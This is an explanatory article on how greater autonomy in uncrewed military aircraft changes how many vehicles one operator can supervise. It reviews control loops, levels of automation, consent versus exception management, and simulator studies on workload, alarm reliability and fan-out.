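# How greater vehicle autonomy changes the number of uncrewed vehicles one operator can supervise

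## What the operator does and how vehicle autonomy is graded

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground robot, boat or submarine with no person on board. People operate it remotely, and a large military uncrewed aircraft usually needs more than one operator. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, the Reaper's basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member, who operates the sensors. Since the early 2000s, researchers and armed forces have tried to reverse that ratio so that one person can run several vehicles. Part of the motive is to save money. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) point out in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that fewer operators mean less training and a smaller wage bill.

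Autonomy can let one person supervise more vehicles, because a vehicle that steadies itself, follows a route or plans its own search takes up less of that person's time. *Operator capacity* is the largest number of vehicles one person can supervise while the mission still meets a stated standard. How much a given autonomous function raises this capacity depends on which part of the operator's work it removes.

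### A reconnaissance flight

The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft System Commander's Guide and Aircrew Training Manual* (2014) assigns two people to operate the RQ-7 Shadow, a small reconnaissance aircraft. One flies the aircraft and the other controls the payload, which on a reconnaissance flight mostly means the camera.

In the mode that the Army calls "knob control", the flight operator finds the compass heading to the next point on a map, corrects it for wind, calculates the airspeed that will get the aircraft there on time, and sets heading, speed and altitude on a control panel. Then the operator watches the instruments to see whether the aircraft responds. Two automatic modes remove most of this. The operator can load a flight plan, which the aircraft follows, or pick a spot on the map display, and the aircraft flies there and circles. (Some checking remains. The operator must verify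 that the points, speeds and altitudes suit the mission, and that the aircraft has really entered the selected mode.)

The flight operator also has to monitor the vehicle itself. To check fuel, the operator notes the quantity, reads it again ten minutes later, and multiplies the difference by six to get hourly consumption. The operator then works out whether the remaining fuel covers the rest of the mission, the trip home and the reserve. The operator must repeat the check when the altitude, airspeed or weather changes.

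The purpose of the flight is to search the ground, which is the payload operator's job. The Army breaks that job into detection (something is there), identification (what it is), location and reporting. Clues include cut foliage of the wrong colour, shadows too regular to be natural, fresh tracks, dust and disturbed birds. Crews also learn to distrust an easy find, because an enemy may have left it in view on purpose. The Shadow can automate a little of the search by moving the camera in an outward spiral from a point, or in steps across an area marked on the map, but the operator still has to recognise what comes into the picture.

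Other missions require different combinations of these jobs. *A UAV Mission Hierarchy* (Nehme, Cummings and Crandall, 2006) lists the operator's functions for missions from mapping to electronic warfare. To find a target, the operator must monitor the aircraft's health, supervise its position, interpret sensor data, positively identify the target, track it if it moves, and notify whoever needs to know. A cargo flight requires only health monitoring and path supervision. Health monitoring is the only function listed for every mission.

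This work divides into two kinds. *Vehicle handling* keeps a vehicle flying or driving, on route and out of trouble, and includes tasks such as setting a heading, checking fuel and steering round a storm. A *judgment task* involves interpreting what the vehicles find or deciding what to do about it, such as whether a shape under the trees is a truck, and whether to report it or keep following it. In practice, a judgment task can create handling work. For example, when a building hides the road from the camera, the flight operator moves the aircraft to the other side of the road.

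### Three nested loops

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) sorts the same work into three nested control loops. In a control loop, a person or a computer repeatedly compares what is happening with what should be happening and corrects the difference.

- **Motion control** is the innermost loop. It keeps the vehicle stable from moment to moment, within what aerodynamics allows. A person who does it relies on practised, largely automatic skill.
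- **Navigation** is the middle loop. It gets the vehicle where it should go, through its waypoints, on time, and clear of threats and no-fly zones.
- **Mission management** is the outermost loop. It covers watching the sensors and deciding, from what they show, what the vehicle should be doing there at all.

Health and status monitoring runs alongside all three. The operator does it only occasionally and gives it much lower priority once anything else becomes urgent.

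Vehicle handling therefore takes in the two inner loops and the health monitoring, while judgment tasks belong to the outer loop.

Each of the nested loops acts through the one inside it. A navigator, human or software, corrects a route by changing the heading, which works only if the aircraft can hold a heading. A payload operator can identify a vehicle only if the aircraft is under control and positioned where the camera can see the vehicle. In a Shadow road search, the payload operator keeps the crosshairs on the road until the aircraft drifts out of position, then stops the scan, waits while the flight operator repositions the aircraft, and starts again.

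So a person responsible for all three loops has to attend to the innermost first, whatever else is waiting. Similarly, when several emergencies occur at once, the U.S. Army's rule is that the one most critical to the safe operation of the aircraft comes first. Because hand flying has priority and takes a large share of the operator's attention, less is left for navigation and the mission. Cummings and colleagues connect numerous crashes of the Predator, an earlier American drone, with violations of this order of priority. Operators violate it when they are overloaded or attend to the wrong loop.

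The problem gets worse with several vehicles, because an operator who is hand-flying one aircraft cannot safely look away to help another. Cummings and colleagues therefore proposed an arrangement in which automation handles motion control and routine navigation on every vehicle, and the operator works mainly through a single mission manager for all of them. They thought the same arrangement could work for other vehicles, such as ground vehicles and submarines.

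The 2007 paper leaves the outer loop to a person because mission decisions require judgment, experience and abstract reasoning, which it says automation generally could not supply. That view reflected the software of the time. The three loops do not depend on it, because they describe the work, which is the same whether a person or a program does it.

### Levels of automation

Within any one loop, the operator and the computer can share the decisions in different ways. The usual measure is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). It runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer does everything and ignores the human. Cummings and colleagues merged some of the levels to make six. The table applies each of the six to one invented problem, a storm across an aircraft's route.

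| Level | Original levels | How the decision is made | With a storm ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | The operator decides without help | The operator studies the weather map and works out a new route |
| II | 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options | The screen shows every route that the fuel allows |
| III | 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The screen shows a handful of the safest routes |
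| IV | 4–5 | The computer proposes one option and acts if the operator approves | The aircraft takes the proposed route once the operator accepts it |
| V | 6 | The computer proposes one option and acts unless the operator vetoes it in time | The aircraft takes the proposed route when a countdown runs out |
| VI | 7–10 | The computer decides and acts alone | The aircraft goes round the storm |

At Level IV, called *management by consent*, the automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At Level V, called *management by exception*, the automation carries out the action unless the operator vetoes it within a set time.

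Management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, though on the screen the difference might be only one button and a clock. Under consent, the vehicles wait for approval, so a busy operator delays them all, and the queue of proposals grows with the number of vehicles. Under exception, the vehicles proceed unless the operator intervenes, so they also act on any mistake the operator misses. The US Army ran its Patriot air-defence missiles by exception in the Iraq war, with about 15 seconds for a veto. Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues attribute this partly to *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a computer's recommendation without checking it, but add that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the operators lacked training.

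In the six-level form, Cummings and colleagues merged levels 7 to 10 because the human cannot intervene at any of them, but this hides differences in what the operator is told. The full table in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) shows that at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the operator as necessary, at level 8 only on request, at level 9 only if its program selects the event for reporting, and at level 10 it ignores the operator altogether. These differences affect *situation awareness*, the operator's knowledge of where the vehicles are, what they are doing and what is about to happen. An operator who has lost it is badly placed to step in when the automation fails. Chen and colleagues also warn that at level 10 the operator only watches, which people do poorly, growing complacent and missing things.

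A second gap in the scale is that it grades only decisions, and much useful automation makes none. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. The ten levels describe the third stage, selecting an action. *Automatic target recognition*, software that marks or ranks possible targets in sensor images, works at the second stage, analysis. It could save an operator hours of watching empty fields without changing who makes each decision.

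A vehicle has a separate level of automation for each control loop. A Shadow following a loaded flight plan is at level VI in motion control, since nobody on the ground is working its control surfaces. It is at a lower level in navigation, because the crew picked the route and the aircraft only flies it, and at level I in deciding what the camera has found. A better autopilot would make the aircraft more autonomous in one sense, but the payload operator would be exactly as busy as before. Cummings and colleagues had to grade each loop separately when they compared nine studies. One experimental set-up was at level IV in navigation and level I in mission management, and another had the reverse. Calling both "semi-autonomous" would hide this difference, so a claim that a vehicle is more autonomous should always specify which function is more automated.

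Control methods also differ in what the operator has to specify. Under *waypoint control*, the operator gives points on a map and the vehicle travels between them by itself, as the Shadow does in its automatic modes. Under *goal-based control*, the operator states tasks or priorities ("search the valley, but look at the bridge first") and software chooses the vehicles and routes. Under *mission-level automation*, the software also coordinates the vehicles and adapts the plan, so the operator directs the group as a whole. If one aircraft drops out, the others take over its share of the valley without a new instruction.

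These terms describe what a command contains, and the levels describe who makes the final decision, so the two can combine freely. A goal-based planner might need the operator's consent for every route, or it might send the aircraft unless someone objects. In either case, the operator's work shifts from handling the vehicle toward managing the mission. Ernst et al. expect this shift even in crewed fighters, where planning and managing tasks for escort drones would become a main part of the pilot's job and classic piloting a smaller one.

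### What operator capacity counts

Operator capacity is defined relative to a stated standard, and the number can change a lot with that standard. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) allows a single qualified pilot to operate a Reaper in the non-critical phases of a flight, and the sensor operator's seat may be empty during those phases above 2,000 feet. One person is then enough if the standard is keeping the aircraft safely in the air, but the empty seat is a problem if the standard is finding the target.

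Researchers have often left the standard for acceptable performance vague. Cummings and colleagues found that in the studies they compared, expert observers generally judged whether performance was acceptable. They accept this as a valid way to assess one experiment, but it gives no basis for comparing a missile study with a reconnaissance study, or for making predictions. They wanted an explicit measure, such as a penalty score that adds up fuel use, missed targets, and delays caused by slow human decisions. Such a measure makes it clear that operator capacity depends on the standard chosen. If missed targets count more heavily, capacity may fall even though neither the vehicles nor the operator has changed.

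Counting the vehicles on a screen can also mislead, because an operator may monitor an aircraft without managing its mission. Porat and colleagues studied the two tasks separately. They first asked how many aircraft one operator can "supervise", meaning monitor for health and status. In the original version of this task, the operator compared 13 health readings per aircraft with a checklist and followed each aircraft's position on a map. They then asked how many aircraft one operator can "control", which means managing the mission and the payload as well. An aircraft can count toward the first number even if nobody is watching its camera feed. People who state how many drones one person can run do not always specify which number they mean.

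Suppose, for illustration, that in every ten minutes each aircraft needs eight minutes of vehicle handling and two minutes of judgment. One operator can then run one aircraft. If automation takes over all the handling, each aircraft needs only the two minutes of judgment, so the operator can run five. A better autopilot can't raise that number because there is no handling left to automate. This is a *plateau*, the range in which more autonomy of a given kind no longer raises operator capacity. Running more than five aircraft would require shortening the judgment or accepting a lower standard.

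Even five is optimistic, because it holds only if the aircraft make their finds one at a time, evenly spaced, and the operator loses nothing in switching between them. Porat and colleagues note that switching can cost operators their orientation and situation awareness. If the standard also requires the operator to look at every find within a minute, two aircraft that spot something at the same moment are enough to break it, since the second find has to wait two minutes.

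## From hand flying to autopilot: one pilot with one or two aircraft

In the early 2000s the U.S. Army planned to merge the two crew jobs on aircraft like the Shadow, and then to give a single operator several vehicles. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, tested both changes in a simulator at the University of Illinois. Each student pilot did both crew jobs alone, with one aircraft on one mission and two on another. *Human Factors* published the work in 2005, and Cummings and colleagues used it as the low-autonomy end of their comparison of nine studies.

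### The simulated mission

Each aircraft had its own monitor, joystick and keypad. The monitor showed the camera's view of the ground, a map, a message box and four gauges.

A mission had ten legs of five to eight minutes, each ending at an assigned target that was easy to find. At the start of a leg, the pilot received the target's coordinates and a question about it, such as how many tanks stood near a building and on which side. The message disappeared after 15 seconds, but the pilot could press a key to see it again. On arrival, the pilot put the aircraft into an automatic circling pattern, zoomed in and answered the question aloud.

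On each leg, the pilot also had to look for one camouflaged bunker. From 6,000 feet, a pilot could rarely spot a bunker without looking straight at it. After finding one, the pilot circled, zoomed in, and reported which weapons stood around it and in which compass direction.

Meanwhile, the pilot had to watch the gauges for system failures. In each gauge, a white bar drifted slowly up and down, and it entered a red zone when the system failed. The pilot had about 30 seconds to notice the failure before the gauge reset itself. After noticing it, the pilot had to key in which system had failed and where the aircraft was.

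Each pilot worked in one of three conditions:

- In the joystick condition, the pilot steered by hand and read everything from the screen.
- In the spoken condition, the pilot still steered by hand, but a voice gave the instructions and an audible alarm announced failures.
- In the autopilot condition, the pilot typed in the next target's coordinates and the aircraft flew straight there. If the pilot stopped to inspect a bunker, the aircraft went back to its route by itself afterwards.

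Hand flying was easy in this simulator. Speed and altitude were fixed, there was no turbulence, and an aircraft left alone kept flying straight. Software therefore handled motion control in every condition, and the autopilot took over only the steering part of navigation. The joystick condition was closer to the Shadow's "knob control" than to flying with a stick, and a comparison with harder flying might have shown a larger benefit from the autopilot.

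Wickens and colleagues tested 36 pilots, as they report in their methods section, although they give the number as 24 in their abstract. The larger number fits their statistical tests, which have 33 degrees of freedom for error across all three conditions (36 pilots minus three groups) and 22 between two conditions (24 minus two). Each condition therefore had a small group of 12 pilots. All held at least a private pilot's licence, and they practised on the simulator for only 10 to 12 minutes.

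### What the second aircraft cost

In each cell below, the first figure is for one aircraft and the second is for two.

| Measure | Joystick | Spoken messages | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports on assigned targets | 86% → 92% | 86% → 78% | 89% → 88% |
| Time to report on an assigned target | 28.8 → 29.1 s | 21.9 → 26.9 s | 21.2 → 25.6 s |
| Camouflaged bunkers found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |
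| Time to report on a bunker | 18.8 → 22.3 s | 19.9 → 21.0 s | 18.9 → 17.4 s |
| System failures caught | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Time to notice a failure | 7.2 → 10.9 s | 3.6 → 3.9 s | 8.3 → 11.2 s |

Pilots maintained their performance on the main mission. Neither the second aircraft nor the condition had a statistically significant effect on the speed or accuracy of reports on assigned targets. Pilots who steered by hand strayed from the route by about 2.8 km on average, and they strayed no further with two aircraft than with one. Wickens and colleagues conclude that pilots protected the main mission at the expense of other tasks.

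One of those things was memory. With one aircraft, joystick pilots called the instructions back 2.9 times per leg, and with two aircraft about 4.2 times. With the autopilot the increase was much smaller, from 1.5 to about 1.9, because a pilot who has typed in the coordinates no longer needs to remember them. (The original table lists 41.6 and 18.9 for two aircraft, but these look like totals for ten legs, since the graph of the same data stops at six.)

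Adding a second aircraft most clearly hurt the search for bunkers, lowering the share found by 13 to 17 percentage points in every condition. The autopilot raised that share by much more, so a pilot with two aircraft on autopilot found a larger share of bunkers than a pilot steering one by hand.

Part of that gain came from better steering. Hand-flown aircraft wandered so far that only 73% of the bunkers came into the camera's view with one aircraft, and 68% with two. The autopilot also helped pilots find the bunkers that did come into view. Joystick pilots found 76% of those with one aircraft and 52% with two, while pilots with the autopilot found 92% and 79%. The 16-point gain with one aircraft was only marginally significant, but the 27-point gain with two was clearer. Not having to steer seems to have helped more when the pilot had more to look at.

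An audible alarm helped pilots respond to system failures more than an autopilot did. Without the alarm, a second aircraft delayed the pilot's response by about three seconds, whether or not there was an autopilot. With the alarm, pilots noticed failures in under four seconds, and the second aircraft made no reliable difference. Wickens and colleagues' own test found no significant difference in failure detection between the autopilot and joystick groups, though they also credit the autopilot with better detection.

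Wickens and colleagues give "a very qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether one operator can handle two aircraft, and the answer depends on the standard of performance. Even with a joystick, an operator could handle at least two aircraft if the standard was to reach the assigned targets and report on them about as well as with one. But an operator could handle only one aircraft, even with an autopilot, if the standard was to find nine out of ten bunkers.

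Based on the same figures, if two aircraft on autopilot pass 20 bunkers between them, two pilots with one aircraft each would find about 18, and one pilot with both would find about 16. With joysticks, two pilots would find about 11 and one would find about 8. Whether using one fewer pilot justifies missing two or three more bunkers depends on what the bunkers contain.

### What the autopilot left alone

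Wickens and colleagues rated each task from 0 to 2 for how much perception, thinking and response it demands of a pilot. They based the ratings on judgment rather than measurement, so the numbers give only a rough order.

| Work | Joystick: perceive, think, respond | Autopilot: perceive, think, respond |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a course | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Flying the leg | 1, 1, 1 | ½, 0, 0 |
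| Looking for bunkers | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Inspecting a target | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Watching the gauges | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dealing with a failure | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |

The autopilot changes only one row of this table, though it also makes the instructions easier to remember, which is rated separately. Between targets, a pilot flies the leg, looks for bunkers and watches the gauges all at once. The ratings for these tasks add up to 6 with a joystick and 3½ with an autopilot. During an inspection, when the workload is highest, the pilot inspects the target and watches the gauges, and the ratings add up to 7 with or without the autopilot.

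In the terms used for the Shadow crew, flying the leg is vehicle handling and inspecting a target is a judgment task. The autopilot removed nearly all of the vehicle handling, but the judgment task was already more demanding.

The ratings are crude, but they did predict some of the results. Wickens and colleagues added up the demands for each of the six combinations of condition and number of aircraft, then compared the totals with the pilots' performance. The correlation was 0.96 for how often pilots called back instructions and 0.93 for how many bunkers they found, which is encouraging but not conclusive with only six points in each comparison. The totals predicted the detection of system failures poorly, with correlations of 0.49 for the share caught and 0.18 for the time to notice. A single total ignores whether pilots see or hear a warning, which made most of the difference in how well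 they detected failures.

### Why inspecting a target blocks other work

Psychologists have three main theories of why tasks interfere with each other, and the Illinois experiments partly tested them. Under *single-channel theory*, a person does one task at a time and the others have to wait. Under *single-resource theory*, a person can do several tasks at once, but they all draw on one limited pool of attention. Under *multiple-resource theory*, there are separate pools, such as one for seeing and one for hearing, and two tasks interfere most when they need the same one. On this theory, a driver can listen to the news but can't safely read it because reading and driving both require seeing.

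Wickens and Dixon (2002), in *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, point out that more than one of these can be true. A person may do tasks in parallel while they are light, then do them one at a time when they become too heavy. An extreme case is *cognitive tunnelling*, in which an operator fixates on one task and neglects the others for too long.

In the two-aircraft experiment, pilots switched back and forth between the two monitors, contrary to the strictest single-channel account, in which they always finish one task before starting the next. If that account were right, a second task that arrived a second earlier would have waited a second longer, but Wickens and colleagues found no such pattern. When tasks on the two monitors overlapped, pilots generally took longer to finish both than they would have taken doing one after the other. The extra time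 was greatest with the joystick, where pilots also had to steer both aircraft.

Inspecting a target is hard to combine with other tasks because the pilot has to watch the zoomed image, work the camera with one hand, and keep track of which way is north while the aircraft circles. In the 2002 experiment, in which 18 pilots each flew only one aircraft at a time, audible alarms helped pilots catch failures during ordinary flight but not while they were inspecting a target.

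In the 2003 experiment, however, pilots caught nearly all the failures that an alarm announced, including those during inspections. Wickens and colleagues attribute this to the prizes of $10 and $5 they had added for the best two pilots in each group of six. They infer that tunnelling is at least partly a choice that a motivated pilot can avoid. This result is tentative because it relies on comparing two separate experiments, and there were too few failures of each type for a statistical test.

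Even if it is right, it helps only with things that make a noise. A pilot who is inspecting a target can hear an alarm from the other aircraft but cannot also watch the other monitor for a camouflaged bunker, even with a prize at stake. Wickens, Bagnall and colleagues (2011) later modeled Predator crews in *A Cognitive Model of the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, scoring the conflict between two tasks from 0 to 1. Two visual tasks on widely separated displays score the full 1.0, a visual and an auditory task 0.7, and listening while working a control by hand 0.4. In the model, the operator drops one task altogether when the conflict is too great. At the time, nobody had checked the model's predictions against performance in a Predator simulation.

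### Why a perfect autopilot was not enough

Pilots who used the autopilot in the 2003 experiment found fewer bunkers with two aircraft than with one, even though the autopilot never made a mistake. The second aircraft added a second camera picture, which the pilot had to look at directly to search. The monitors were far enough apart that the pilot usually had to turn to see the other one.

Eye tracking from a later experiment suggests that pilots had little attention to spare. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where pilots looked while flying a single aircraft on a similar mission. Between inspections, pilots with no alarms spent 50% of their time looking at the camera picture, 37% at the map and 13% at the gauges. Pilots with perfectly reliable alarms spent only 6% of that time looking at the gauges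 and 59% at the camera picture.

Watching two camera pictures at that rate would take more than all of a pilot's time, even if the pilot never looked at a map or a gauge. This probably overstates the problem, since pilots may look at the camera picture when nothing else needs their attention. An autopilot can free much of the time spent on the map, and a good alarm can free most of the time spent on the gauges, but the pilot still has to search the camera picture for bunkers.

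Inspecting a bunker with one aircraft makes it harder to watch the other. Pilots with two aircraft on autopilot took about 17 seconds to report on a bunker. In that time the other aircraft, flying at 70 knots, covered roughly 600 metres of ground that the pilot could only glance at. Sometimes bunkers appeared on both monitors at once.

To find more bunkers with two aircraft, the pilot would have needed help with the search itself, or a picture that took less looking.

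### When the automation makes mistakes

Real automation is less reliable than the simulator's autopilot, and Wickens and colleagues expected "substantial problems" for a pilot with two aircraft if the automation failed. The eye-tracking figures show why, since a pilot who does not trust the autopilot has to go back to watching the map. The follow-up experiments tested this idea with unreliable alarms.

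In the 2005 experiment by Wickens and colleagues, 39 student pilots each flew one aircraft. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were 60% reliable. Over ten failures, one of these unreliable alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. Pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

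In ordinary flight, every group caught every failure, and even an unreliable alarm sped up the response. The trouble came when a failure happened in the middle of other demanding work, such as inspecting a target:

| Alarm | Failures caught under high workload | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s |
| Mostly missed failures | 58% | 14.8 s |

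Under pressure, pilots did much worse with an unreliable alarm than with no alarm. Pilots who had heard false alarms were slow to believe a real one. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, against 4.5 seconds with the perfect alarm, and then spent about seven more seconds checking that the failure was real. Pilots whose alarm missed failures looked promptly when it did sound, but they did not trust that silence meant nothing was wrong. They spent 19% of their time watching the gauges, more than pilots with no alarm, yet were no better at detecting failures. They also found fewer bunkers, though that difference was only marginally significant.

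False alarms may do more harm than missed failures. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two simpler tasks: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick and watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Students whose alarm often sounded for nothing were worse at telling real failures from normal readings than students whose alarm often missed failures or students with no alarm. Their joystick work also suffered, even while the alarm was quiet, which suggests that they had started checking the gauge themselves.

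The same problem can affect automation that helps with judgment tasks. Dixon and colleagues describe another simulator experiment in which false alarms from an unreliable target-finding aid disrupted pilots' other work at least as much as its misses did. They report similar effects in a simulation with several aircraft, where each false alarm takes the operator's attention away from more than one vehicle.

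## Approve or veto: one operator with four aircraft

The Illinois autopilot flew to a point the pilot had chosen. If something changed on the way, the pilot had to work out how to respond. In a series of U.S. Air Force experiments, software also proposed the response, and one operator supervised up to four aircraft.

### Three ways to deal with an event

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) gave operators one, two or four simulated aircraft in an experiment that McCarley and Wickens summarise in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*. The aircraft followed preprogrammed routes, so operators did not have to steer them. Operators had to find four targets at unknown locations, three enemy and one friendly, while avoiding enemy fire and handling events. Some handled the events without help. Others had a decision aid that acted either only if they approved (management by consent)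 or unless they vetoed it (management by exception). The aid was correct either 100% or 95% of the time.

Operators working by consent had the highest mission efficiency, which is the number of enemy targets destroyed divided by the number of missiles fired. Those working by exception did only about as well as those with no aid.

Too little automation and too much seem to have hurt for different reasons. Without the aid, operators managed events less well as the number of aircraft grew. When the aid worked by exception, operators were less likely to catch its false alarms than those working by consent, and they rated their own situation awareness especially low when the aid made mistakes. Operators working by consent didn't have to think up a response, but they still had to look at each proposal before anything happened, which probably explains why they caught more errors and rated their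 own situation awareness highest.

The efficiency score favours consent, though, because it penalises careless shots but not shots taken late or never taken, which are the most likely drawbacks of having to approve everything. An operator who destroys three enemy targets with three missiles scores 1, and so does an operator who destroys one target with one missile and never finds the other two.

Workload ratings under consent rose with the number of aircraft, as they did with no aid, and when the aid made mistakes, operators found consent more work than exception. The experiment tested no more than four aircraft, so it can't show how many more an operator could supervise before falling behind on approvals.

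### How long to wait for a veto

Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2004) compared consent and exception again, with two or four aircraft and no unaided group. Operators responded to unidentified aircraft, changed routes, picked out targets in images from their own aircraft, and watched a status indicator. Software helped with the routes and the images. It was right about images 75% or 98% of the time and about routes 75% or 100%. Under exception, it acted after 40 seconds on an image and 15 seconds on a route.

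This time neither approval nor veto was consistently better. Four aircraft were harder to supervise than two. Operators were slower with images, routes and the indicator, and their aircraft spent longer in threat zones. When the software was less reliable, operators dealt with fewer images and made more errors.

One reason for the tie may be that operators working by exception often carried out the software's proposal themselves before the time limit expired, which made working by exception close to working by consent. They did this more often with two aircraft than with four. McCarley and Wickens suggest that the time limit may have been too long. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, suspect that operators didn't trust the recommendations or weren't evaluating them properly.

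A second experiment, also with four aircraft, set time limits of either 15 or 40 seconds for an image and either 10 or 15 seconds for a route. The limits hardly changed operators' ratings under consent. Under exception, the short limits led operators to finish tasks faster than in any other condition, but they did both tasks worse and reported a higher workload. Exception saves work only if the operator is willing to let the software go ahead, since an operator who wants to check everything still has to do so, and within the time limit.

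*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* cites the 2002 and 2004 studies together as evidence that consent is better than exception, but only the 2002 experiment supports this.

*Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004) compared three aircraft with five on similar tasks. McCarley and Wickens report that operators identified as many enemy targets with five as with three, but took longer to respond to unidentified aircraft and to approve new routes, completed fewer of the indicator tasks, and rated their workload and situation awareness as worse. Like the Illinois pilots given a second aircraft, they maintained their performance on the main task but did worse on the others. Whether five aircraft are too many therefore depends on which tasks are used to judge performance.

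### Four aircraft on a strike schedule

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan tested operators who each supervised four aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Cummings and Mitchell describe the experiment in detail in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, with a time window for each target. The operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened, made sure each aircraft armed and fired at the right time, and answered questions in a chat box.

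Each operator had one of four versions of the schedule:

- a table of target windows and arrival times
- a coloured timeline with the same information
- the timeline plus a forecast, which highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once and recommended changes to avoid them
- the timeline plus automatic arming and firing by exception, with up to 30 seconds for a veto

Twelve people took part, three with each version. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each flew two half-hour missions, which ran at about four times real speed. One mission had 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat or target. The other had 13, which came in bursts of two or three within a minute. Operators earned points for destroying the right targets and for checking the damage afterwards. They lost points for attacking wrong targets, flying into enemy fire and bringing aircraft home late.

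In the quieter mission, the four groups did about equally well. In the busier one, scores generally fell, and operators with the forecast did significantly worse than everyone else.

The forecast was meant to reduce workload, but it drew operators' attention to future conflicts. Under pressure, they treated a conflict 15 minutes away as no less likely than one in the next five minutes. Operators could ask to postpone an attack, and the chance of approval ranged from zero at the last moment to nearly certain 15 minutes ahead. They kept requesting delays to resolve conflicts across the whole schedule, and neglected more immediate tasks. The recommendations could make this worse, because each one fixed a single conflict regardless of whether it created another later.

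Mitchell and colleagues report that exception had the best results on several measures. But in the busier mission, its overall score did not differ significantly from the plain table's. Across both missions, the version of the schedule had only a marginally significant effect (p = 0.076). Each group had three people, so one unusual operator could change the average a lot. The experiment provides stronger evidence that this forecast hurt performance than that exception improved it.

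Overloaded operators coped in two ways. One man concentrated on two of his four aircraft at a time, so he was effectively supervising two. He missed three targets, and one aircraft strayed slightly into a dangerous area. Another tried to manage all four at once and did worse. He missed six targets, sent an aircraft through a threat area, and left one circling for nearly five minutes before he noticed that it had stopped following its plan.

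### Why the results differ

The Air Force and MIT experiments did not give the same jobs to software.

| | Air Force, 2002 | Air Force, 2004 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft per operator | 1, 2 or 4 | 2 or 4 | 4 |
| What the software did under consent | Helped manage events | Proposed target choices and new routes | Forecast busy periods and proposed delays |
| What it did under exception | Helped manage events | Proposed the same choices and routes | Armed and fired weapons |
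| How often the aid was right | 95% or 100% | 75% to 100% | No set rate; orders changed during the mission |
| Result | Consent best | No consistent difference | Consent worst; exception level with the simpler displays in the busy mission |

The Air Force study changed who had the final say on a given proposal, whereas the MIT study gave its two groups help with different tasks. Operators with the forecast still had to arm and fire every weapon themselves, and they also had a list of future problems to think about. Operators managing by exception had several tasks taken over by the automation, and their only new task was deciding whether to veto its actions. Cummings and Mitchell treat the forecast version as the closest equivalent to the Air Force's consent condition, but its poor result is little evidence on whether approving is worse than vetoing, though it does show that a decision aid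 can add more work than it removes.

The effect of the automation also depended on how much time operators had. The MIT groups' results differed only when events arrived in bursts, and in the Air Force's second 2004 experiment, management by exception became a burden when operators had little time to veto. An operator with time to spare can make up for a poor aid by ignoring it or checking it carefully.

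The effect of reliability is harder to isolate. McCarley and Wickens estimate that automation must be right around 80% of the time to help, but they stress that this figure is far from absolute and depends on the task. In the first 2004 experiment, software that was right 75% of the time led to more errors. In the second, reliability affected only one measure, the share of images that operators handled correctly. Software errors are also more disruptive in some tasks than in others. An operator who spots a bad route loses a few seconds, while a false alarm from target recognition software can lead the operator to inspect an empty field.

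### Aircraft that wait for attention

Mitchell and colleagues also looked at how long aircraft waited for the operator. They started from a formula for the number of ground robots one person can control, known as *fan-out*:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to put it back on track. Suppose each aircraft can go 12 minutes without attention and then needs three minutes of it. In those 12 minutes, the operator can attend to four others, so fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5.

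This assumes that the operator turns to each aircraft as soon as it needs help. In practice, an aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Mitchell and colleagues add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

WTQ is the time an aircraft spends queuing behind others. WTSA is the time lost to poor situation awareness, when an aircraft needs help and the operator doesn't know it. Interaction time already includes the wait while the operator works on an aircraft's problem. If each aircraft in the example queues for one minute and goes unnoticed for two, fan-out drops to 12/6 + 1 = 3.

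Exception should shorten the queue, but it doesn't help the operator notice problems. Unnoticed problems, such as the aircraft left circling for nearly five minutes, accounted for most of the waiting in the MIT experiment. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) calculated that even under exception, waiting caused by unnoticed problems cut predicted capacity by 36%.

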